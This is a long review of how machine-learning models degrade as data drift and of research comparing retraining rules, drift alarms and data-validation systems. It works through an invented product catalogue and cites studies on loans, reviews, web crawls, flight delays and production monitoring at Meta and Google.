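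The abstract reports an average performance fall of 20% over all the tasks, a figure people often quote and sometimes attribute to the arXiv task alone. Accuracy on the arXiv task fell by about 15% of its starting value, and the six falls in the table also average about 15%, or 11.5 points. Even 15% overstates how much models typically degrade over time, because Yao and colleagues only accepted datasets on which models got substantially worse. They also tried 13 training methods, many designed to cope with changing data, and none consistently beat ordinary training.

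### Loans and flight delays

Statisticians knew about this problem long before these benchmarks. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, calls it population drift. He used records of 92,258 customers who took out two-year personal loans from a large British bank between 1993 and 1997, about 9% of whom turned out to be bad payers. A rule built on data from just before this period and never updated misclassified more and more customers as the years passed.

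Hand then compared a simple linear rule with a more complicated decision tree. He built both on every second customer among the first 5,000 and tracked their performance up to the 60,000th. The tree started out better, but its lead began to fade around the 40,000th customer. That was also about when the bank could first have used it, because it takes two years to learn whether a two-year loan has been repaid. Hand's explanation is that complicated models gain their extra accuracy from fine details of the training data, which are less likely to last than the broad pattern.

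The much-quoted claim that 91% of machine-learning models get worse with time comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022). The figure describes 128 combinations of a model and a dataset, none of them a system in use. Four standard models predicted numbers in 32 datasets: delays at 15 airports, the prices of 11 shares, waiting times at four clinics, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. For each combination, the researchers simulated 20,000 launches, each time training the model on the year before a random launch date and comparing its error a random number of days later with its error at launch.

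The paper gives no threshold for counting a combination as degraded, so the 91% could include very small rises in error. The 15 airports are also all in one country, so they are far from independent cases. The individual curves are more informative. On the same weather data, a neural network worked well for about a year and then deteriorated quickly, while a linear model stayed accurate throughout.

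A frozen model's expected error changes only if the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers changes, so Vela and colleagues go too far when they conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon that data drift cannot fully explain. Their curves do show that a model can fail even when the quantity it predicts looks steady on a chart, and that the same drift can affect two models very differently.

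### Portraits, reviews and abstracts

The broadest comparison of model types is from July 2026. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, used three collections of dated records:

- 37,921 American yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013, from which a model predicts the pupil's sex.
- 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, in seven product categories, from which it predicts the number of stars.
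- Titles and abstracts of arXiv papers from 2000 to 2025, which it assigns to seven subjects.

They divided each collection into periods of half a year for the reviews and a year for the others. For every period, they trained a model on all the data up to that point and tested it on every period, earlier and later. The scores form a grid with a row for each training cutoff and a column for each test period. The diagonal holds the scores on unseen cases from the cutoff period, and the cells for later periods show how the model's performance changes over time. Holzinger and Colletti use "decay" for the average difference between the diagonal scores and the later ones.

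On the portraits, they compared simple networks that ignore the layout of the image, transformers, and two kinds of convolutional network, which look for local patterns. They also trained a small final layer on top of each of nine frozen, pretrained image models. On the text, they compared networks that average the words and ignore their order, convolutional networks, transformers, and recurrent networks, which read word by word. All four kinds took their input from RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019. They also tested seven or eight frozen language models with a small final layer.

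For the reviews, the measure is the squared error in stars, averaged so that each star rating counts equally. Lower is better.

| Model | Error in the cutoff period | Error in later periods | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (BiLSTM-M) | 0.696 | 0.824 | 0.128 |
| Small transformer | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.090 |
| Small word-averaging network | 0.766 | 0.841 | 0.075 |
| Frozen RoBERTa | 0.856 | 0.944 | 0.088 |
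| Frozen ModernBERT | 1.022 | 1.086 | 0.064 |
| Frozen DeBERTa-v3 | 0.806 | 0.849 | 0.043 |

The recurrent network degraded fastest, with its typical error growing from 0.83 to 0.91 stars, and DeBERTa-v3 degraded most slowly. Holzinger and Colletti see the same pattern in the portraits, where the convolutional networks led at the start but lost about 14 points, while the frozen models lost 8 to 10. They conclude, much as Hand did, that the features that make a model most accurate in its own period are the first to lose their value, and that the model with the best test score is often the least robust in use.

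Their tables support the first half of this better than the practical advice. Even the recurrent network, which aged fastest, made smaller errors on later reviews than DeBERTa-v3. On the portraits, the large convolutional network got 79% right in later years. The two steadiest models got 62% and 58%, where guessing gives 50%, so they had little accuracy to lose. A company choosing a model should compare scores on later data, since a small decay may only mean that the model was poor from the start.

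Frozen pretrained models do not always hold up well either. When trained on portraits up to 1944, they lost 21 points on average, while the convolutional networks lost 17. On the arXiv abstracts, most models started at an AUROC of about 98% and lost about three points, but DeBERTa-v3, the steadiest model on the reviews, lost 6.5.

The rise in error also depends on the time since training. The next table gives the average rise on the reviews for four training cutoffs, and the average time from each cutoff to the later test periods.

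| Trained up to the first half of | Average gap | Recurrent | Transformer | Word-averaging | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 5 years | 0.242 | 0.173 | 0.117 | 0.131 |
| 2017 | 3.5 years | 0.134 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 0.068 |
| 2020 | 2 years | 0.094 | 0.080 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| 2023 | 6 months | 0.059 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.039 |

Much of the loss appears within six months, as it did with the Iowa liquor data. But the rows differ in more than age. The 2014 models were trained on only half a year of reviews, and the 2023 models were tested on a single period, which may have been unusually hard. The recurrent networks did worse than the word-averaging ones on later reviews only at the 2014 cutoff. At the other three cutoffs, they still made smaller errors.

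### Models trained on dated web crawls

Common Crawl, a non-profit archive, has published dated copies of a large part of the web since 2007, and most language models are trained on them. The dates let researchers train on one month and test on the next. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) used 114 copies, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model on the first month, updated it with each later month in turn, and tested the versions on months after their training data ended.

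Their measure is perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. The table compares a three-billion-parameter model with one of the same size trained on all the months together.

| Text | Excess perplexity around the version's own cutoff | Excess perplexity on later text |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation of PyTorch, a software library from 2016 | 0% | 19% |
| Whole crawl | −1% | 16% |
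| Programming answers on Stack Overflow | 5% | 15% |
| News sites | 0% | 10% |
| Wikipedia pages | 2% | 6% |
| Documentation of NumPy, a much older library | 7% | 7% |
| Answers to mathematics questions | 3% | 1% |

Here the subject matters more than the type of model did in *Drift Happens*. The same model aged quickly on a young software library and not at all on mathematics. Products in a catalogue probably differ in a similar way, with phone accessories changing faster than flour, so one average rate of ageing for the whole catalogue could be misleading.

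Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate small model on each year of three collections drawn from Common Crawl and tested it on all the other years. To allow for some years being harder to predict, they subtracted the loss of the model trained on the test year itself. With L(s, t) as the loss on year t of a model trained on year s:

excess loss = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

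The excess grew smoothly with the gap between the years. It was larger when the model was tested on text written after its training period than on text written before it, and a deployed model always has to handle later text, the harder case.

They also tested 19 open models on 12 dated datasets to see how well past scores predict the next one. Predicting from the latest year's score instead of the average over all past years cut the error by about a third. Choosing models by the latest score or by extending the trend, instead of by the average, also roughly halved how often they picked a model more than two points worse than the best. A company that tests its classifier every month should therefore trust the latest result more than the yearly average, if each month has enough labels.

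### Do larger models age more slowly?

In Li and colleagues' experiments, using a larger pretrained model did not reduce excess perplexity on later text. With the same amount of training text, a model of one billion parameters had 17% excess perplexity on later months, and a model of three billion had slightly more. Each figure is relative to a reference model of the same size, so the larger model may still have predicted later text better in absolute terms.

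*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Lazaridou and colleagues, which found that language models get worse on text from after their training period and that increasing model size alone does not fix this. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) cites Zhu and colleagues' finding that newer models were more capable but often declined faster on questions about later events. In *Drift Happens*, the smallest convolutional networks lost slightly less performance on the portraits than the larger ones, but on the reviews the largest was the steadiest of its family.

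Some tests find no decline. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), language models did about as well on recent exams as on older ones, including exams that appeared after most of the models had finished training. Exams like these mostly test settled knowledge. Medical guidelines change, and *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that accuracy on current guidelines fell roughly in a straight line with the year of the guideline, with no sudden drop at the training cutoff. This is probably because recent guidelines appear in fewer documents than old ones. The official cutoff date may therefore make a model look more up to date than it is, because its training data contains little about the last year or two before the cutoff.

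Performance can improve on later data. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on two tasks. Both did better on questions about more recent news but worse at predicting which papers a more recent scientific article cites.

### Other things that change with the date

The most serious problem for recent replays is that later text leaks into the model. Holzinger and Colletti's classifier for arXiv papers up to 2008 takes its input from RoBERTa, which was trained on text from the following decade. They acknowledge that RoBERTa had already learned the vocabulary of the later papers, which helps to explain why the classifier lost so little accuracy. The same would happen if the invented company tested a 2026 language model on its 2024 catalogue. The model's training data might include text about walking pads, which appear only later in the replay, so the measured ageing would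 be too small.

To avoid this, some groups train models that cannot have read later text. *Wieszcz-XIX* lists several, including TiMaGPT, a series of 12 small models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, and ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, with a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. A safeguard that takes less compute is to run the replay with both the pretrained model and one that the company trains from scratch on its own titles.

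Seasonal changes can look like model ageing. Vela and colleagues found that errors in predicting flight delays and waiting times rose and fell over 365 days, although the data showed no visible yearly cycle. A network trained on three months of weather had higher error peaks than one trained on a full year. A catalogue model trained on the summer months could look badly aged in December and recover by the following July. Replays that start in different months help distinguish the two effects, because a seasonal dip falls on the same calendar date in each replay, while ageing depends on the time since training.

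The correct labels may also change. Hand points out that banks often define a bad customer as one who falls three months behind with payments, and could change this to four months. Relabelling the old cases would then require the original payment records. Yao and colleagues give an example from arXiv, where attacks on neural networks were once a security topic and gradually became a machine-learning one. If a replay scores each period with the labels people gave at the time, we cannot tell changes in the products from changes in the labelling. Insee's fall from 89% to 80% had the same problem.

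The collection can also change even if the world stays the same. Thomas and colleagues found the sharpest shift in their web data in 2017, when the number of distinct sites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. That year, Common Crawl started including pages within two links of the million most popular sites. A catalogue would show a similar jump if the company added ten shops, and the jump would look like ageing in the replay unless the engineer scored the old shops separately.

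### How far reviews and abstracts resemble a catalogue

None of the datasets in these experiments is a shop catalogue. The Amazon reviews come closest in subject, since new products and new words for them keep appearing. But customers write the reviews, and the model predicts star ratings, on a scale that has not changed since 2014. Sorting arXiv titles is more like the company's own task, because the texts are short, the people who offer the item write them, and there are many categories (172 in *Wild-Time*). But the categories are research fields, and a paper's title does not include a price or a brand.

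All these records are also clean. No selector fails and no shop switches its prices to cents, so the measured drops in performance don't include the effects of format changes or stale data. In this respect, a real catalogue model should do worse.

A product classifier should do better at first than a model that sorts reviews or papers, because much of a catalogue stays the same from one month to the next, while every review and every paper is new. Suppose the classifier correctly sorts 92% of the products on sale at training time but only 84% of those that arrive later. If 1% of offers are replaced each day, its accuracy on the whole catalogue is still 89.9% after 30 days, then falls to 85.3% after 180 days and 84.2% after a year. This decline looks gradual, although accuracy on new products is 84% throughout. A replay that scores only new products would show the whole eight-point drop in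 the first month.

Statistics Canada's 43 months of checked clothing offers cover a shorter period than the reviews but would suit a replay. A company can also run one on its own archive if it has kept the raw titles. Labelling a random 500 offers from each of the past 12 months would take its staff about 100 hours. If they label all the offers now, in shuffled order and under the current category list, a change in the labelling rules cannot be mistaken for ageing. With 500 labels a month, the replay would detect the eight-point drop but not a one-point drop.

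## Experiments that compare rules for retraining

Once a company knows how fast its model ages, it has to decide when to fit the model again on newer data. Researchers have compared five kinds of rule:

- Never retrain, and keep the first model.
- Retrain on a schedule. Insee, for example, proposed twice a year.
- Retrain after a drift alarm, when a test finds that the inputs have changed.
- Retrain after a measured fall in accuracy on newly labelled cases.
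- Retrain when the errors it should prevent would cost more than the retraining.

### The cheapest schedule

Suppose that one retraining costs R euros, including labels, computing and checks. Suppose also that the extra errors of an ageing model cost nothing on the day of training and a euros more with each day that passes. A company that retrains every T days then pays, on average per day,

C(T) = R/T + aT/2

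The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. The total is lowest where the slope, −R/T² + a/2, is zero:

T = √(2R/a)

With R = €2,000 and a = €5, T is √800, or about 28 days. The average cost is €141 a day, half of it for retraining and half for errors.

A value of €5 could be realistic for the invented catalogue. If 1% of offers are new each day, and the model is eight percentage points less accurate on new products, about eight more offers are wrong each day. A value of €5 then means that each wrong offer costs 62.5 cents a day. The company doesn't need exact figures, because retraining twice or half as often as the optimum raises the total cost by only 25%.

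The formula assumes that errors keep growing at the same pace. In the catalogue they level off at about 800 a day, or €500, once nearly all products are new. Compared with a fully aged model, a fresh one saves €500 on its first day and 1% less each day than the day before, for a total of €50,000. If one retraining cost more than that, never retraining would be cheapest.

Scheduled retraining also works badly when change is sudden. When the new category list in change D makes 800 more offers wrong overnight, the company loses €500 a day. The next scheduled retraining is 14 days away on average, so the company loses an average of €7,000 before then. A labelled sample would reveal the fall in accuracy within hours, and retraining at once with corrected labels would cost €2,000. If the new data are faulty, the formula doesn't apply, because retraining may make things worse.

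### Frozen models and scheduled retraining

Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026), in *From Competition to Collaboration*, trained a classifier to predict which questions on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, will attract many readers. They built it on BERT, a Google language model from 2018, and tracked it for 52 weeks. Its AUROC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45, so by the end it ranked questions worse than random guessing. A second version, which they retrained every 13 weeks on all the data so far, mostly stayed between 0.65 and 0.70 and jumped to about 0.80 at each of its three retrainings.

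This is a large gain for three retrainings, but it comes from one classifier and one schedule. The jumps suggest that 13 weeks between retrainings was too long, since most of the gain disappeared before the next one. But if the new training data included questions from the test week, the peaks would partly reflect memorised answers.

By contrast, Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, found that retraining less often kept sales forecasts about as accurate and cut computing costs. The study tested ten kinds of model on daily sales of 28,298 product-and-store combinations at Walmart and weekly sales of 15,053 products, mostly from American online sellers. The schedules ranged from retraining whenever new sales data arrived to never retraining. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) puts the possible saving in computing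 costs at up to 75%.

The difference probably comes from the models' inputs. A forecasting model takes each product's recent sales as input, so even a frozen one uses current data, while a frozen text classifier has learned only the words in its training set. Zanotti also kept only products with at least two years of daily or three years of weekly sales, which excluded the new products that make a catalogue model less accurate over time.

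### Alarms against the calendar

The Dutch bank ING forecasts how much processor time and memory its servers will need. *Prepared for the Unknown* (Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues, 2025) compares the bank's monthly retraining with retraining after a drift alarm, using 16 series recorded from eight machines between February and November 2023. The detector computes features such as variance for an eight-week reference window and for the latest two weeks, and raises an alarm when the two sets of features differ too much. At the end of any week with an alarm, the system retrained the model on all the data so far.

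The alarms cut the number of retrainings by 50% to 67%. Compared with monthly retraining, the forecast error was lower on seven series, the same on one and higher on eight. Most differences were small, but the error was 19% higher for the memory use of one machine, whose load changed suddenly and for short periods. After each alarm the detector is inactive until it has filled a new reference window, and the researchers think it missed changes during that time. The first retraining also came too soon, when the data contained too little of the new pattern.

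Katalay and colleagues tested a rule that retrains a model when a weighted sum of drift measures passes a limit. Across seven anomaly-detection datasets, a model that was never retrained averaged 69% accuracy. Retraining on a fixed schedule and retraining by the weighted sum both reached 75%. The schedule used three retrainings at a cost of 160.6, and the weighted sum used 1.4 at a cost of 108.1. Retraining after any detected shift had a cost of 130.5.

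Neither comparison shows that the alarm triggered retraining at good moments, because a schedule with equally few retrainings might have done as well. Valli V and Ji (2026) added such a schedule in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*. Their agent uses drift and performance figures for each batch of 200 flights to decide whether to update a model that predicts delays. It learns from a reward that rises with the model's F1-score and falls with each update and its computing time.

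Over six runs, the agent updated the model after 1.6% of batches and reached an F1-score of 0.207. Updating every ten batches gave 0.172, and updating after three drift warnings in a row gave 0.155. The agent used 88% less computing time than the ten-batch schedule and 31% less than a schedule that updated the model about as rarely.

These figures are weak evidence about when to retrain, because the model hardly worked under any rule. Its balanced accuracy was between 50% and 51% for the agent and both of these rivals, and guessing would give 50%. About 17.5% of the flights were late, so predicting a delay for every flight would give an F1-score of 0.30, well above the agent's. The frozen model's results are zero on every measure, even balanced accuracy, so they can't serve as a baseline. One side experiment is still informative. When the researchers rewarded accuracy instead of F1-score,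 the agent made 169 updates instead of eight and its F1-score fell from 0.229 to 0.181.

Retraining when measured error rises does not rely on the inputs. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021), a paper on Amazon's tool for monitoring deployed models, compared this rule with retraining at regular intervals in a simulation. For the same number of retrainings, the error-based rule gave a clearly lower average error.

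### Rules that include the price

Drift alarms don't take the cost of retraining into account. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) introduces CARA, an algorithm that does. It estimates the accuracy lost by keeping an outdated model, then searches past data for the threshold or interval that would have had the lowest total cost, counting both retraining and lost accuracy.

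In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) fit a simple regression to the error rates of past models, using the dates of training and testing and the size of the shift between them. The regression predicts the errors of the current model and of future models. Their rule is to retrain if doing so lowers the total cost under a pessimistic forecast, the 95th percentile.

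They express the price as α, the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. For the catalogue, with a day as the period, α is 2,000 / (10,000 × 0.625) = 0.32. They also prove an upper limit on the number of retrainings r in the cheapest schedule over T periods:

r ≤ T − √(α/L)

Here L is the largest difference in error rate between two models trained one period apart and tested on the same data. In the catalogue L is about 0.0008, or eight offers in 10,000, so the square root is 20. A company that will use the model for only 20 more days should therefore not retrain it. Over a year the limit is 345 retrainings, which doesn't help in choosing between 13 and 50.

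Regol and colleagues tested their rule on five real and two artificial datasets. It had the lowest average cost on six of them across a range of retraining costs. CARA had a slightly lower cost on flight delays, although the abstract describes the new rule as consistently better on all seven datasets. The table shows the results for electricity prices when the cost of retraining was low (α = 0.1) and high (α = 0.9).

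| Rule | Retrainings, cheap | Accuracy, cheap | Total cost, cheap | Retrainings, expensive | Total cost, expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN alarm | 1.0 | 70% | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| Best interval in past data | 1.0 | 69% | 2.54 | 1.0 | 3.34 |
| CARA threshold | 0.3 | 66% | 2.73 | 0.0 | 2.78 |
| Forecast of errors | 2.5 | 75% | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| Perfect knowledge of the future | 5.6 | 83% | 1.93 | 0.0 | 2.68 |

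The alarm triggered one retraining whether retraining was cheap or expensive, which was too few when it was cheap and too many when it was expensive. The forecasting rule came close to the lowest possible cost when retraining was expensive, but it retrained less than half as often as it should have when retraining was cheap.

### Retrain, wait or go back

A company can also respond to an alarm by asking a person to look or by rolling back to the previous model. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) combined these two responses with retraining. Their system retrains only if a detector has raised an alarm, labels have arrived for at least 70% of the 2,700 training cases, and accuracy has fallen by five points or more. If a detector raises an alarm but either of the other conditions isn't met, the system alerts a person.

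A new model then has to pass a trial. It handles 20% of cases until 300 of them have labels, then all cases until another 600 have labels. If it does more than three points worse than the old model, the system switches back to the old one.

The researchers ran this system and six simpler policies on 13 streams of labelled cases, eight of them real and five with planted changes. Labels arrived 800 cases late. A policy's score was its number of correct predictions minus penalties for its actions, with the penalty for a retraining measured in wrong predictions.

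When one retraining counted as no more than one wrong prediction, retraining on a regular schedule or after every alarm scored best on every stream, with a tie on one. The combined system beat all three simpler rules (never retraining, the schedule and the alarms) on only four streams, and only when the weight given to a retraining fell within a certain range. On two versions of the electricity data with planted changes, these ranges were 41 to 1,013 and 237 to 961 wrong predictions per retraining. Above the range, never retraining was better.

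For the invented company, one retraining costs as much as 3,200 wrong offers, which is above all four ranges. But the ranges depend on the length of the stream, and the electricity data have only 45,312 cases, equal to less than five days of the company's offers. The company has far longer to recover the cost of retraining its catalogue model.

On the stream with one sudden planted change, the combined system retrained twice before the change, compared with 17 times for the alarm rule. But its conditions take time to meet. A company that labels 100 offers a day would need 19 days to collect the 1,890 labels that the system requires, and more time for the trial.

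### When retraining hides a fault

Retraining after every alarm can do harm when the data are faulty. Suppose the invented company retrains automatically. After a drift alarm, the system collects ten days of offers, which people label correctly from the titles, and trains a new model on most of them. It tests both models on the rest and puts the new one into use if it does better. Then change B happens, in which the shop that supplies a fifth of the offers switches its prices to cents. The accuracies in the table are invented and leave out ordinary ageing.

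| Days | This shop's prices | Model in use | Accuracy, all shops | Drift alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1 | Euros | Original | 92% | Quiet |
| 1–10 | Cents | Original | 87% | On |
| 11–40 | Cents | Retrained on days 1–10 | 90% | Quiet |
| 41–50 | Euros | Retrained on days 1–10 | 86% | On |
| From 51 | Euros | Retrained on days 41–50 | 92% | Quiet |

1. On day 1 the drift test on prices raises the alarm.
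2. On day 10 the system retrains. The new model learns to rely less on price. On the test offers, which contain the same fault, it gets 90% right and the old one 87%, so the system replaces the old model.
3. On day 11 the new training data become the reference window. Today's prices match it, so the alarm goes quiet, although the prices are still wrong.
4. On day 41 an engineer repairs the scraper. The new model has never seen this shop's prices in euros, and its accuracy falls to 86%. The alarm now goes off because of the repair.

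*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes this cycle at Meta. If a new version of an app breaks the sound, the data about sound become wrong, and so does any model trained on them. When engineers fix the sound, the model's performance drops again. According to the paper, engineers often take longer to fix such a bug than the few hours or days between retrainings.

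In the invented case, the two retrainings and 17,000 extra errors cost about €14,600. Keeping the original model until the repair on day 41 would have cost €12,500, so retraining added only about €2,100. If the fault had lasted much longer, retraining would have been cheaper. Most of the loss came from the alarm being silent. An engineer who checked the price column and converted the prices after two days would have limited the loss to about €600.

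### Safeguards against faulty training data

The first safeguard is to validate the data before every retraining and block retraining if a check fails. For change B, the two useful checks are the number format in the raw text and the ratio of each price to the previous day's. Shankar and colleagues point out that a system that blocks too often leaves an outdated model in use. The first version of Meta's validation system sent an alert whenever the share of filled-in values in a field fell by more than 30%, and it raised so many false alarms that engineers silenced it.

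Their replacement, GATE, describes each field on each day with six numbers, such as the average and the share of filled-in values. It measures how unusual these numbers are compared with the past week's, averages the results over groups of related fields, and compares the day with the most similar earlier days without faults. The researchers tested it on two Instagram systems, each with about a month of data and more than 20,000 fields. With the alarm limit set to catch 90% of the days that led to poor performance, its alarms were on average 2.1 times as precise as those of an earlier method. The study did not measure how much accuracy a company gains by blocking retraining on those days.

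Validation can also miss this kind of fault. In one stream, Sadeghian and colleagues designed a fault to evade their check, which tested each field as a whole. A unit change affected only part of the data, and some values were missing. The check caught 0.5% of the bad rows, compared with 99.9% for a cruder fault that put random values in every field. In a catalogue, a change of unit usually affects every row from one shop, so a separate check for each shop is more likely to catch it.

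The second safeguard is to compare the old and new models on a trusted labelled sample. *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (2026) describes a document classifier that retrains automatically and scores every new version on a fixed set of examples kept out of the training data. A fall in overall accuracy, or in the F1-score of a critical category, blocks the new version. The invented company could use 1,000 offers from before the fault with checked prices. If the original model gets 920 right and the retrained one 860, the company keeps the original.

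Sadeghian and colleagues compare two models by counting only the cases that one gets right and the other wrong:

z = (new model's wins − old model's wins) / √(all such cases)

If the retrained model wins 20 of the 1,000 offers and loses 80, z is −60/√100 = −6, which would almost never happen by chance. Their system puts a new model into permanent use only if z is at least 1.

A fixed sample goes out of date. It contains no walking pads, so it can't show whether a new model sorts them better. After change D, its smart rings still have the label "jewellery", so a correct new model would be marked wrong on them. The company therefore has to relabel the sample whenever its category list changes. The company should also test both models on recent offers. If the new model does better on recent offers but worse on trusted ones, either the world or the copy has changed, and someone should look at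 the data before the new model goes live.

A trial on live cases would not have stopped the bad model in change B, because during the fault the retrained model does better on the offers that arrive, by 90% to 87%, and so passes. On day 41, an engineer who has kept the original model can restore it within minutes, which avoids losing about €3,750 over ten days and paying for another retraining. This rollback works only if the company records which days of data each model learned from.

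So far, the experiments give little support for rollback. On the stream with the partial unit change, Sadeghian and colleagues' system rolled back about nine times per run but predicted only 56% of flight delays correctly, compared with 61% for retraining after every alarm, 60% for a regular schedule and 54% for no retraining. However, the planted fault lasted until the end of the stream, so a model that had learned the faulty data suited all the remaining cases, and the experiment never tested a repair like the one on day 41. The researchers also attribute the low score to their label rule, which left new models with fewer training cases. When they removed the trial, and rollback with it, the score rose on 11 of the 13 streams at the lowest retraining costs, because the trial had rejected many models that would have helped.

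After a rollback, the system also needs a rule for when it may retrain again. Sadeghian and colleagues built a stream with a short fault followed by a real change. A fixed 5,000-case pause in retraining lasted into the real change in all 30 runs. A pause that ended once 200 cases in a row looked clean was always over before the change, and accuracy was 4.5 points higher than with the fixed pause. They designed the stream to produce this situation, so the result shows that a fixed pause can overlap a real change, but not how often that happens.

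### How much old data to keep

A retraining rule also has to specify which data the new model is trained on. Fono and colleagues and ING's system kept everything, while Sadeghian and colleagues trained on a limited number of recent cases. Keeping old data gives the model more examples, especially of rare products. If the company labels 500 offers a month and 0.2% of them are smart rings, three months of labels contain three rings, while a year's contain twelve and also cover one Christmas. But old data may have outdated labels or wrong prices, and the model learns from them how shops used to word their titles.

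The best amount of training data differs between sources. When Sadeghian and colleagues raised the number of training cases from 2,700 to 4,000, their system made about 3,100 more correct predictions on average across four streams. On two streams of insect-sensor data, it made about 43,500 fewer correct predictions, roughly a tenth of all cases, probably because the longer window mixed data from before and after further changes. *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) proposes a test of whether enough data have accumulated since a change, and compares it with fixed windows of 128, 512 and 2,048 time steps. Such a test could have helped with the ING machine whose first retraining came too soon.

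*Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) found that training on a sliding window of recent data used less energy than training on the full history in every comparison except one, where the detector never raised an alarm and so neither version retrained. For a small product classifier, though, labels probably cost far more than electricity, so discarding old ones is wasteful.

The company can keep its old data and correct the faults in it. Converting the stored prices after change B and relabelling old smart rings after change D both cost less than labelling a new year of offers. To choose the length of the history, the company can train models on 3, 6, 12 and 24 months of archived data and test each on the month that follows. The length may matter little, as it did when Insee varied how far back its training data went.

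## Reports from companies that run models in production

The comparisons of retraining rules replayed recorded data, and in most of them a program acted on every alarm immediately. In a company, many alarms go to engineers, who may be busy with another fault or tired of false alarms. Companies could show how well monitoring works under those conditions, but they seldom publish the evidence.

### Nine live tests among 78 methods

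*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a literature review from November 2026, has the broadest count. The reviewers narrowed 7,186 search results to 94 sources. Sixteen only report on practice, for instance through interviews. The other 78 present a method or tool for monitoring models, with the following evidence that it works.

| Evidence | Conference and journal papers | Preprints, vendors' websites and similar | Total |
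|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Tests offline or under controlled conditions | 13 | 11 | 24 |
| Tests in live production | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 24 | 54 | 78 |

Of the 94 sources, 39 are websites for monitoring products, which is why most of the 45 sources without evidence are from vendors. A third of the conference and journal papers tested their method in live production.

Vendors' websites usually give figures on use. Coralogix claims more than 4,000 customer teams, and Superwise claims more than ten billion monitored predictions. These figures don't measure how well the products detect drift. Sentry claims that one customer handled incidents 20% to 30% faster, but the reviewers found no formal evaluation behind the figure. They also had to leave out web sources whose terms restrict research use or comparisons with competitors.

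The count of nine depends on how the reviewers searched. They included only methods that practitioners had built or used, so the share with live tests would be smaller among all published detectors. But they did not use "data validation" as a search term, and their reference list omits Meta's GATE and IBM's work on sales forecasts, both of which used data from running systems.

Companies ran six of the nine live tests and academic teams ran three. The review names only four of them. One is Tyra, a tool for models in government. Another is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block attempts to bypass a language model's safety rules and are unrelated to drift. The third, Data Sentinel, checks data against declared rules. The fourth is a LinkedIn system, described by Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) in *AlerTiger*, that looks for unusual movements in models' inputs and output scores.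 They built one system for many teams because labels are scarce and models and fields are often replaced, which leaves little history for tuning a separate monitor to each. A system that reads only inputs and scores can't detect change D, the move of smart rings to electronics.

In the evaluations, researchers mostly measured model accuracy, the speed of the monitoring software and the size of changes in the data, and rarely measured effects on staff or the business. The reviewers also separate direct from indirect evidence. A detection rate measures the monitor itself, whereas a rise in the model's accuracy after an alarm may only mean that retraining would have helped on any day. Concept drift is the least monitored property, covered by only two of the 94 sources. One of them is CDSeer, Ericsson's detector, which asks an expert for a few labels.

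### Data validation at Google, Amazon and Ant Group

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Breck, Zinkevich and colleagues, 2019) reports that hundreds of product teams at Google used the company's data-validation system to check several petabytes of live data a day. Engineers probably wouldn't keep running the checks if they were useless, but these figures don't show how many faults the checks caught or how many alarms were false.

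Someone has to set the limits for checks like these. *Deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines* describes an Amazon software library that profiles a large dataset, suggests rules from the profile, and can derive limits from past measurements. *Automated Data Validation in Machine Learning Systems*, by Biessmann, Golebiowski and colleagues, also from Amazon, explains that the limits matter because even subtle changes in the inputs can make a model behave unpredictably.

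Meta already had checks of both kinds when Shankar and colleagues began their work, but the checks did not catch failures precisely enough. Engineers had to write rules for tens of thousands of fields, many of which other people had created, and nobody could keep the rules up to date as data changed and staff left. The invented company has four fields from each of 50 shops and needs at most a few hundred rules, so it would hardly have this problem.

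Rules are harder to write for text fields than for numbers. At Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, staff used to write text patterns by hand and rewrite them whenever a format changed. Incorrect data often crashed services on one of the company's platforms. *Automatic String Data Validation with Pattern Discovery* (2024) describes a program that learns the patterns from examples, much as DataProg did for scraped fields. In one case with dates, it passed the valid data and blocked the invalid data, while a commercial tool, Ataccama ONE, blocked both. This is a single chosen case, so it doesn't show how often either tool is wrong.

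*Auto-Validate* (2021) reports a larger test on files from Microsoft's own data pipelines. For each of 1,000 columns, a program learned a rule from the first 10% of the values, and the researchers applied the rule to the other 90%. If a rule raised any false alarm, they set its recall for that column to zero. This scoring is harsh but suits daily use, where people soon ignore a rule that fails on good data. The two parts come from the same stored column, so they probably share a format. The test therefore can't show how long a rule lasts before a supplier changes the format and someone has to replace the rule.

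### How good Meta's alarms were

Meta's study measured how well alarms matched real failures, using data from two Instagram systems in the summer of 2022. Shankar and colleagues marked a day as failed if the model's loss rose clearly above its average for the past week, if its predicted probabilities were too far off, or if clicks fell sharply. They used three levels of severity, and an engineer confirmed that the marked days had problems worth fixing. The baseline was an earlier method that compares each day's statistics with those of similar past days.

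| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Failed days, mildest definition | 33% | 59% |
| Failed days, strictest definition | 17% | 44% |
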